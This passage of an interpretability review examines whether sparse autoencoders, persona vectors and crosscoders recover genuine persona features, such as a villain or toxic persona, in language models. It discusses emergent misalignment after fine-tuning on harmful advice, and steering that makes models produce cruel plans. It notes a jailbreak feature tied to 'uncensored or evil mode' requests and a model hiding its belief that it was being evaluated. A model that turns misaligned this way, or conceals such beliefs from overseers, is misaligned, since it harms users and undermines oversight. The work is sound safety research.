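"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" added a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the feature duplicated information already in the smaller SAE, so it had to replace the corresponding features there rather than be added to them. There were too many combinations to test, so the paper used cosine similarity as a shortcut. For GPT-2, it classed a feature as new if its cosine similarity with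 every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with the 768-feature SAE. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar feature in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Small dictionaries therefore omit some features as well as merging others, so a persona feature missing from one is weak evidence that the model lacks that persona.

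Other features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features of a smaller one, the opposite of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with colored shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colors and three shapes with six features, two of them active at a time. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. The combined features add no information, but the sparsity rule favors them, just as it favored a single giraffe feature in the animal-drawing example.

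The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE, rather than on the model's activity. The second SAE had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to rebuild each feature. The "Albert Einstein" feature broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

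Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. They are unsure whether such a list exists, and they did not study very large SAEs.

The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is strong. The Einstein result is harder to interpret, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and the unexplained variance could include whatever is specific to Einstein. A direction can also be similar to the directions for related concepts without being a combination of them. GPT-2 might store Einstein as a unit and place it near "scientist" because the two lead to similar predictions. The same caution would apply if a second SAE split feature #10 into "crime", "insults" and "fiction".

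### The wrong number of active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct number of active features per token, and that using the wrong number corrupts the features. Researchers often treat the number as a trade-off, since fewer active features are easier to read and more give a better reconstruction.

Their simplest simulation had five concepts, each present in 40% of the examples, so an average of two were present in each example. The fifth tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active features recovered all five directions perfectly. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct answer but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average. Training moved it away from the correct answer, and the features for the other four each picked up some of the fifth concept's direction. When the fifth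 concept instead tended to be absent when the others were present, their features picked up a negative amount of its direction.

Mixing reduces error because an SAE that can use too few features can partly rebuild a concept by adding it to the features that usually accompany it. In a larger simulation, 11 of 50 concepts were present on average, but the SAE could use only five features. The mixed features it learned had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error. Too low a limit affected every feature, while many stayed intact when the limit was too high, although that also caused mixing.

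For real models, where the true directions are unknown, one suggested check is the average absolute cosine similarity between features, which tends to rise when features share components that don't belong to them. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the best number of active features by this measure was about 200, and the SAEs also detected labeled concepts best at that number. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100.

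The right number of active features isn't always 200. Chanin and colleagues had found that first-letter features in Gemma-2-2B were cleanest with roughly 25 to 100 active features, depending on the layer. The right number may even differ between concepts within one dictionary, since a Gemma SAE with 750 active features seemed to have too many for some and too few for others.

The correct number for GPT-4o is unknown, so we can't say whether 64 was too low. If it was, feature #10 would include some of whatever usually accompanies villains in text, such as violence, and a negative amount of whatever rarely does, such as patient instructions. Steering with #10 would then make GPT-4o both more violent and less like a helpful assistant, and researchers couldn't attribute the result to a villain persona alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this mixing explains some of the disappointing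 results of steering with SAE features.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues accept that SAE features vary with dictionary size and sparsity but deny that this counts against the existence of true units, which they call atoms. They expect this variation when dictionaries are too small or too sparse.

They write each activation vector as *f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*), where the columns of *A* are *M* directions of length one and *z*(*x*) lists how much of each is present in the text *x*. Their uniqueness theorem has three conditions:

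- **Sparse codes.** At most *K* of the coefficients in *z*(*x*) are above zero, and none is negative.
- **Well-separated directions.** There is a fixed γ > 0 such that ‖*Av*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖ for every *v* with at most 2*K* nonzero entries. This means that no combination of up to 2*K* directions comes close to canceling out.
- **Rich combinations.** Every set of *K* features occurs together in so many different proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

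Suppose another dictionary *B*, with *m* well-separated directions and at most *k* active at a time, describes the same vectors exactly, so that *f*(*x*) = *Bu*(*x*). Then *B* and *u* must be the same as *A* and *z*, apart from the order of the features, if any of these conditions holds: *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*; *k* < *K*; or *m* < *M* and *k* < 2*K*. The researchers checked their theoretical results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The theorem doesn't cover dictionaries that are larger than the true one and allow *K* or more active features at a time.

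The colored shapes don't meet the richness condition, so they aren't a counterexample, even though the nine combined features describe each shape with one active feature where the six basic features need two. No shape is both red and blue, and each color or shape is either fully present or absent. If blueness and squareness varied independently in strength, a single "blue square" direction couldn't match every proportion of the two. Persona traits might vary in this way, since a speaker can be very sarcastic and slightly hostile, or the reverse.

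Real SAEs are usually too small to hold every atom, and they reconstruct the activity only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle". Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that atom *i* is present, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the *m* most common. An SAE with *m* features, the right sparsity and close to the lowest possible error will recover atom *i* if

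*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*),

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m*. As the dictionary grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and more atoms pass the test, starting with the most common. The guarantee is fairly weak. If the probability of the *i*-th most common atom is proportional to 1/*i*², a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many atoms, although simulated SAEs recovered far more than the theorem promises.

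The basic version of this principle requires each atom to occur sometimes without each of the others, which gangsters and villains violate. For such hierarchies, the researchers prove that a large enough SAE can recover *when* the broad and narrow features are active, but not necessarily their directions. With *x* as the amount of villain and *y* as the amount of gangster,

*xv* + *yg* = (*x* + λ*y*)*v* + *y*(*g* − λ*v*)

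for any λ ≥ 0. Both sides use two features, active on the same texts. A monitor could use the gangster feature from either side. But with λ = 1, steering along *g* − *v* would add "gangster" while subtracting "villain", so a feature can be a good detector and a misleading tool for steering.

Absorption corresponds to a negative λ in the same equation. Peng and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the narrow concept can be stronger than the broad one. If a text had 0.5 of "villain" and 1 of "gangster", full absorption would require a villain coefficient of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which an SAE can't produce. The absorption proof instead assumes that both concepts always have strength 1. The two results are therefore compatible, and how much absorption to expect depends partly on how concept strengths vary in real models.

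### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that common features persist as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For each model, they trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on 90 million texts.

About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Matching by activity instead of direction gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. These figures are compatible with the stitching results, because most features of a small dictionary can survive in a larger one even if a large share of the larger one's features are new.

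The theory also predicts overlap between SAEs trained on different texts. Across five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it, pairs of SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal components, which depend more on the particular data, had a median overlap of 1% and never more than 15%. Features that matched tended to be common in both collections, so a villain feature could be real even if an SAE trained on recipes and manuals lacked it.

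Training data can also affect how useful the features are. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared GPT-2 SAEs trained on general web text with ones trained only on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Both kinds had interpretable features, but editing the names the model was tracking required changing fewer features in the specialized SAEs. When two relevant properties differed slightly in strength, though, even the specialized SAEs tended to learn only the stronger one, and they sometimes split a two-way distinction into many features. OpenAI trained its SAE on pre-training text, so it may miss distinctions that matter mainly in chats.

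The atomic theory predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues found examples of this among features for the first letters of a text. For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the percentage of texts on which the broad "starts with a" feature was active.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
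| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

They explain the dip by comparing intermediate features to molecules. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the SAE has only one feature for them, it learns mostly "pet". With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general pet feature disappears. With three, it can learn each atom separately. For hierarchies of letters, places and species, average recovery at every level was best at the two largest dictionary sizes.

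However, the largest SAEs also had more active features per text than the smallest, 128 compared with 32. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from having too few active features, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results. Making a dictionary larger while keeping the number of active features the same may therefore not bring the broad features back.

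On this account, GPT-4o's sarcasm features could be molecules that share a sarcasm atom. If so, an SAE with more active features should contain a separate sarcasm feature, and the features for particular settings should become less alike. The letter features showed a similar change, with the median cosine between features for an initial "a" falling from 0.144 in the 32K dictionary to 0.008 in the largest.

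These tests count against the idea that most features are accidents of one dictionary size, which makes the uniqueness claim more plausible for common features. But the matches used the same lenient threshold of 0.7 as the retraining studies, and all the dictionaries came from the same type of SAE, so they could share a bias. The tests also didn't involve personas or chat models. An embedding model summarizes a finished text, while a chat model updates its activity at every token and uses it to generate the next one. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activity of ordinary language models next.

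### Which conditions personas may break

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse, which in the limit means that only one is present at a time. In one of their examples, three concepts share two dimensions, and two of the concepts have opposite directions. If we call those two cruelty and kindness, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, and give the third concept a strength of 0.5, the SAE outputs 0.2 for cruelty, 0 for kindness and 0.5 for the third, so the weakest concept looks strongest.

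Cruelty and kindness have already canceled each other in the activation vector, and no method could recover their separate strengths from that vector alone, so this isn't really a flaw in the SAE. It is also consistent with the uniqueness theorem, because opposite directions are not well separated. But it is a realistic worry for personas, because many traits have opposites and a character can show both in one speech. A model might also store warmth and coldness as positive and negative values on one axis. That would break the rule against negative coefficients, and a standard SAE would need two opposite features for a single trait.

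Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions under which separately trained SAEs should nearly match. The reconstruction error must be low, features that appear together must have distinct directions, and no two features may always appear together. They also prove that SAEs can learn the same directions and still not match, because the same dictionary can allow different sets of active features for the same vector. In standard TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of active features had an overlap of only 0.40, where 1 means identical. Two SAEs could therefore learn the same direction for a toxic persona but activate it on different sentences.

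In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that their training method finds all the true features if the activation vectors follow a particular statistical model, in which each vector is a sparse, non-negative mixture of features. On language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, a practical version of the method learned more consistent features than the methods they compared it with. The proof does not establish whether persona traits fit the statistical model.

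Sparsity is probably the hardest condition for personas to meet, because traits such as formality, confidence and warmth are present to some degree in almost all text. If 20 such traits were always present, they would take up 20 of the 64 features that GPT-4o's SAE can activate at once, leaving 44 for topics and everything else. They would also break the richness condition, because no text would show the other features without them.

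The toxic persona (#10) is rarer than formality, so it may be sparse enough. A larger problem is that a villain's bad traits tend to occur together, so an SAE that allows too few active features might merge them. This correlation alone doesn't rule out the theory, as long as each trait sometimes appears without the others. Researchers could test for merging by adding text about characters such as honest bullies and charming swindlers to the SAE's training data, and by allowing more active features. If the toxic persona remained a single feature after that, it would be a much better candidate for a unit than if it split into cruelty, dishonesty and threats.

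## Whether other methods find the same personas

Even when an SAE is retrained or given a larger dictionary, it relies on the assumption that a model's activity is a sum of a few directions from a long list. If a model represents a villain persona, methods that don't rely on this assumption should find it too. The main alternative is the persona vector, which researchers compute by subtraction, without a dictionary.

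### How a persona vector is computed

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, for chat models. Researchers choose a trait, such as "evil", and write pairs of instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that calls for its opposite. The model answers the same questions under both. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the answers that pass on both. They average the activation vectors at one layer over the tokens of each answer, average again over the answers in each set, and subtract:

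*v* = *m*₊ − *m*₋,

where *m*₊ is the average with the trait and *m*₋ the average without it. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used 20 questions and five pairs of instructions for each trait.

The subtraction doesn't require a trait to be rare, so it can work for traits like warmth that may be present in almost all text. But it assumes that the trait corresponds to a single direction and that the two sets of answers differ, on average, only in that trait. If the evil answers are also more theatrical, the vector will include theatricality. For example, if the vector combines one unit of "evil" with 0.75 units of a perpendicular "theatrical" direction, its cosine with the pure "evil" direction is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

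Researchers also have to name the trait in advance, whereas Wang and colleagues found the sarcasm features in GPT-4o without looking for sarcasm. The method almost always produces a vector, because any two sets of answers will have slightly different averages. So the existence of an "evil" vector is not evidence of an evil persona. The evidence has to come from how the vector behaves on new text or from its agreement with something else.

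### Persona vectors and SAE features

The obvious test is to compute a persona vector and an SAE persona feature in the same model and measure their cosine similarity. No published study seems to report this for a trait like evil. The closest is *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), which compares the two kinds of direction for step-by-step math reasoning in two Gemma 2 models and describes them only as "somehow correlated".

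*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) connects the methods more directly. It takes the average difference in an 8-billion-parameter model's activity between contrasting answers for a personality trait, decomposes this vector with an existing SAE, and ranks the features that contribute most. This is a reasonable way to find candidate features, but it can't independently confirm the vector, because the same contrasting answers determine both the vector and the ranking.

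Even a good comparison might produce a fairly low cosine. If a persona vector is an equal mixture of *n* perpendicular features, its cosine with each is 1/√*n*, which is 0.5 for four features and 0.32 for ten. A cosine of 0.32 would be far above chance, and would suggest that the SAE had split the persona into parts or that the subtraction had combined several things. A cosine near 1 would be much more informative, because sparsity and subtraction favor particular directions for different reasons.

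### The Assistant Axis

The role averages in *The Assistant Axis* came from a similar procedure. For each of the 275 roles, the researchers wrote five system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) and combined them with 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers per role from each model (Gemma, Qwen and Llama). A judge model sorted the answers by how fully the answering model had taken on the role, and only answers that showed the role counted toward its average.

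The main axis of variation among the roles runs from characters such as ghosts and bards to roles that resemble the default assistant, such as reviewers and consultants. Each model has its own activation space, so cosine similarity can't be used to compare this axis across models. The researchers instead measured how strongly each role lined up with the axis in each model, then correlated these values between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair. For the second axis, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, where the axis seems to separate swarms and hives from individuals, but below 0.61 with Gemma. The third axis differed even more between models.

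The default assistant lies almost at the end of the first axis and nearer the middle of the others. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis separately, as the assistant's average activity minus the average for the other roles. In the middle layer, its cosine with the first principal component was above 0.71 in all three models. Both directions come from the same role-playing answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate data. The two directions worked equally well in interventions, so the models' behavior doesn't favor either one.

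Better support comes from OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o, which contains an "assistant persona" feature that is most active just before the assistant's reply. The SAE's training used no role prompts and did not target an assistant feature. Subtraction and sparse decomposition therefore both found something assistant-like. Because they were applied to different models, we can't check whether they found the same direction.

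The Assistant Axis is a fairly coarse measure. It places the "angel" and "demon" roles about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. The paper cautions that the axis captures only "one notion" of how a model represents the Assistant. It adds that the assumption of a single linear direction is probably flawed, and that the weights may encode parts of the persona that don't show up explicitly in the activations.

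### Do misaligned models share a direction?

If different kinds of bad training data strengthen the same villainous persona, the resulting models should change in the same direction. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this by computing an average-difference vector for each misaligned model. The vectors from different training sets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

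Nadaf found similar convergence in three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. The changes in their activity had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

Models that share a direction could still produce it with different components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) therefore looked for shared attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three subjects. For each fine-tuned model, they copied the output of one head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's activity toward the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three models. Random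 rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average.

The three heads were also partly interchangeable between models. When Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' output from one misaligned model into another, it restored on average 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers. But all the example answers came from the model trained on medical advice, and the researchers warn that their direction may also encode differences in content or style. The models also started from the same weights, so a head that already strongly influenced the relevant layer would tend to rank high in all three.

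A bigger limitation of all this work is that the three training sets share a format in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives bad advice. Li and colleagues compared directions from a wider range of data, including insecure code, answers expressing unpopular aesthetic tastes, and versions of the advice and aesthetic data rewritten as code.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine across layers |
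|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

They conclude that a single misalignment direction may not exist across all settings. The fifth row is the strongest evidence, because the medical content stayed the same but the cosine was only 0.46. These directions must therefore at least partly capture the format of the training data.

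Two vectors with a low cosine can still share a misaligned persona, though. Let *m* be a misalignment direction and *f* a perpendicular direction for format, both of length one. If one dataset produces *m* + *f* and another produces *m* − *f*, the two vectors are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with *m*. In the same way, the toxic persona feature could become more active in GPT-4o after training on either health advice or insecure code, even if the overall changes had a low cosine with each other.

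Some evidence suggests that format is the main cause. Nadaf's contrasts held format constant by changing only the description of the speaker. The resulting persona subspaces for code overlapped with those for other subjects about as much as the others did with one another (0.48 to 0.55 for all six pairs). But those subspaces came from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, so they don't show what fine-tuning on code changes.

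Li and colleagues also argue that misaligned models haven't acquired a general evil persona. The closer a prompt was to the training data in the original model's activation space, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answer was averaged −0.75 across four models trained on insecure code, compared with −0.08 for the original models when instructed to be evil.

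The second average combines very different results from individual models. With the evil instruction, the correlation was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma. A persona could also be easier to trigger with prompts that resemble the training data, just as a person might be ruder at work than at home. The result is evidence against a villain persona that takes over equally in every conversation, but the amplification account could be true without one.

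### Persona vectors during pre-training

The amplification account holds only if personas exist before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them in 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pre-training. These versions hadn't learned to follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, began a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet", and let the model continue.

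Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while a vector for humor barely worked even at the end. Vectors from early in pre-training could steer the finished chat model toward their traits. In a second model, Apertus-8B, persona vectors appeared in the earliest available version, from 1.4% of the way through pre-training.

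The evil persona had formed by the 0.22% point, possibly earlier. Computing a vector requires the model to write coherent text that clearly expresses the trait, which earlier versions couldn't do. They may already have represented cruelty in the text they read without being able to write a cruel character.

The vectors also changed during pre-training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its counterpart from the end of pre-training, and the evil answers became more sadistic as training went on. So the evidence supports an early, lasting ability to represent harmful characters better than it supports a single fixed direction for them.

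The choice of prompt made a similar difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed the evil vector in three ways, from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from short stories. The cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5, although swapping the judge model barely changed any of them. Each vector still made the model more evil in the other formats, and the effect was statistically significant in eight of the nine combinations of vector and test format.

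These three vectors would count as different features by the 0.7 threshold that researchers use for SAE features. They could still share a component, as GPT-4o's sarcasm features may, and that component alone might explain why each vector works in the other formats. But the three vectors could also produce the same behavior in different ways.

### How crosscoders produced false features

A method's results can also fit a plausible theory and be wrong. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, such as a model before and after chat training. Each feature has one coefficient but a separate direction for each model. If a feature's direction in the original model shrinks to length zero, the feature appears to be unique to the chat model, and researchers took such features to be concepts that chat training had created.

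Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder of this kind on Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 "chat-only" features. Most of them were not specific to the chat model. The fault lay in the L1 penalty, which for each feature is

*z* × (‖*d*_base‖ + ‖*d*_chat‖),

where *z* is the shared coefficient and the two *d*'s are the directions.

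The penalty can erase a weak direction. If a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and strength *s* in the original, and *z* is fixed at 1, the best length *r* for the original model's direction minimizes (*s* − *r*)² + α*r*. This gives *r* = *s* − α/2, or zero if that is negative. With α = 0.4 and *s* = 0.15, *r* is zero even though the concept is present in the original model.

The penalty can also split a shared concept in two. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of *z* × (1 + 1) = 2*z*. A chat-only feature and a separate base-only feature together incur *z* + *z* = 2*z*, so merging them into one shared feature doesn't lower the loss. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine of 1 between the two directions.

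A check called Latent Scaling detected the false features. For each supposedly chat-only feature, it finds the multiple of the feature that best fits the original model's activity and divides that by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it.

To prevent the errors, the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a limited number of the strongest features across a batch of texts. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a direction, and a concept split in two now takes up two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features that remained were genuine. The researchers added features to the original model's activity and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Adding the more chat-specific half of the top features removed 50% of the difference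 in predictions over the first nine tokens of an answer, compared with 6% for the other half.

The first error would be particularly misleading for personas, because the amplification account predicts a villain persona that is weak before fine-tuning and strong afterward. An L1 crosscoder can wrongly show that pattern as a new feature. Wang and colleagues avoided this error by keeping one dictionary fixed, but a fixed dictionary can make new features look like old ones. Even the improved crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text.

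The corrected results fit the idea of an assistant persona. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, much like the assistant feature in GPT-4o. Another chat-only feature responded more than three times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?" However, a crosscoder is still a sparse dictionary, so it shares many of an SAE's assumptions.

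### How much agreement is worth

These methods strongly support the information claim. Directions that distinguish characters appear with and without a dictionary, in many models, and before any fine-tuning on bad data. But the agreeing studies are not fully independent evidence, because most of them ask a model to act out a trait, use another model to filter the answers, and average over those that remain. If the evil answers tend to be melodramatic, then persona vectors, probes and SAE rankings based on them will all pick up melodrama.

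Nadaf's controls show why a recurring direction isn't necessarily a persona. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal or casual, overlapped across subjects even more than the persona subspaces did (0.80 compared with 0.51). To check whether the shared persona subspace merely captured style, Nadaf compared the two directly and found that about 82% of it lay outside the style subspace.

Agreement between methods is even weaker evidence for the uniqueness claim. A model could have three perpendicular units for cruelty, dishonesty and contempt, and evil characters might usually activate all three equally. Every persona vector would then point along the sum of the three units, and so would the change from any fine-tuning that strengthened all three. The cosines between studies could be close to 1, even though the shared direction would have a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the model's actual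 units.

### Translating activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could provide a more independent check, because it needs neither a dictionary nor contrasting prompts. The method starts with two copies of a language model. One is trained to turn an activation vector into a written description, and the other to turn that description back into a vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

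The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, they also helped researchers find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to tools that translate a model's activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully decomposing models into interpretable components and toward safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, though the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The shift is a decision about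 priorities, so it isn't evidence that SAE features are artifacts.

For personas, researchers could give the translator activation vectors from a polite villain and from a kind character who swears, and check whether its descriptions mention the character or only the politeness and swearing. Descriptions that identified the characters correctly would support the information claim, but they wouldn't settle where one persona ends and another begins, because they divide characters up the way ordinary language does. The translator is also trained for accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so its descriptions may include plausible guesses.

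The second half of the system, which turns descriptions back into vectors, might allow a more precise comparison. Researchers could change "a cruel speaker" to "a kind speaker" in a description, turn both versions into vectors and subtract one from the other. This would give a persona direction without using an SAE or a set of acted-out answers. If that direction had a high cosine similarity with both the persona vector and a single SAE feature in the same model, the agreement would be much harder to attribute to a shared method.

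## What steering and ablation show about causal role

Several methods find persona directions in a model's activations, but only an intervention can show that a direction affects what the model does. Researchers have steered GPT-4o and several open-weight models with persona features, often with large effects. How much these effects reveal about the model's own computation depends on the kind of intervention.

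### Three tests that can disagree

Adding a direction to the model's activations tests whether it can produce a behavior, and removing the direction tests whether the behavior depends on it. Only tracing directly tests whether the model uses the direction, by identifying which parts of the model normally write it into the activations and which later parts respond to it.

Suppose a model talks like a villain whenever the sum of two internal signals exceeds 3. In ordinary text, villains raise the first signal to 4 and leave the second at 0. Adding 4 to the second signal would also make the model talk like a villain, although the model never raises that signal by itself. Now suppose that villains raise both signals to 4. Removing either one leaves a sum of 4, so the model still talks like a villain, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the removed signal. Removing a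 signal can also reduce coherent threats just by damaging the model's grammar.

### Adding persona features to four open models

Vetter and colleagues ran the broadest version of the adding test. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and a second copy of each model on good answers about the same subject. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes due to the subject alone. For each subject, they listed the 200 SAE features whose average activity was highest in the harmful copy relative to the good one. From these, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested things like jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm.

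The researchers steered well-behaved models with each of these candidates and asked them each of eight open-ended questions 30 times. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. The table shows the highest misalignment rate that any feature reached with at most 10% incoherent answers, next to the highest rate from fine-tuning on any of the three subjects.

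| Model | Features tried | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate, steering | Highest rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 36% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

Of the 126 candidates, 25 (20%) induced misalignment, all of them in the models' middle layers. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3, which is active on requests to put the assistant into an uncensored or evil mode. Amplifying this feature led the model to describe itself as a "harmful assistant" and generate cruel plans, though sometimes with a note that they were hypothetical. As in GPT-4o, the effects differed between features. On the same prompt, one Gemma 2 feature led to megalomania ("One world, one people, all worshipping me"), another to rigid rules about gender, and a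 third to calls for collective action.

To test whether steering makes a model malicious regardless of the feature used, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same lists of 200. They took each feature's best rate of misaligned answers and averaged these rates across features. The random features averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the features they had picked. With 240 answers per feature, 0.06% is about seven misaligned answers out of 12,000.

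The comparison slightly favors the picked features, because the researchers tried extra steering strengths for the promising ones. It also leaves out Gemma 3, the model with the 62% feature. But the gap is far too large for the extra strengths to explain. Wang and colleagues had chosen GPT-4o's persona features for their effect on misalignment, whereas Vetter and colleagues chose theirs from descriptions, before steering. The gap therefore supports the labels, because they predicted the results of a later experiment, even though they were right only a fifth of the time.

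The random features came from the same dictionary as the picked ones, so this control tests only the choice of feature, not the choice of dictionary. Two SAEs that divided the same persona plane at different angles would both pass it, because in both, features near the villainous part of the plane would induce misalignment and features for punctuation would not. Korznikov and colleagues built partly random SAEs that serve as a control for the choice of dictionary, but they haven't tried them on personas.

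Three of the four effective Llama features, and one of the Qwen features, match features that Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen reported in 2025, having selected them differently. This replication is less independent than it seems, because Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs for those two models. The overlap shows that two selection methods can find the same features in one SAE, but a new SAE might not contain them.

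### Activity is a poor guide to steering effect

Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much fine-tuning amplified a persona feature and how large an effect the feature had, though one might expect a correlation if fine-tuning causes misalignment by amplifying these features. Gemma 2's "sarcastic praise" feature ranked fourth or fifth in amplification in every subject but induced misalignment in only 10% of answers, while Gemma 3's jailbreak persona ranked between 87th and 120th and induced it in 62%.

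This weakens the amplification account but doesn't refute it. A feature with a small increase may matter a lot if later layers are very sensitive to it, and steering adds far more of a feature than fine-tuning does. Most of the top 200 features in each list concerned the structure of prompts and conversations, which fine-tuning can change without making a model malicious. But the result does mean that model diffing alone can't identify which features cause the behavior.

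Another of their experiments increased the features' activity by training rather than by steering. They ran the SAEs over a million web documents and collected the 1,000 that most activated each of 23 misalignment-inducing features. Many of these documents were about fictional villains, domination or abuse. Fine-tuning on them increased the activity of the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight cases that feature was among the 200 whose activity rose most. But the models did not become coherently misaligned. They often produced text that looked like web pages instead of answers.

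Cleaning up the documents and pairing them with suitable questions didn't help much. At most 4.6% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, with 32% incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, misalignment rose to 10.4%, with under 10% incoherence. Questions and answers inspired by random documents produced 4.0% misalignment.

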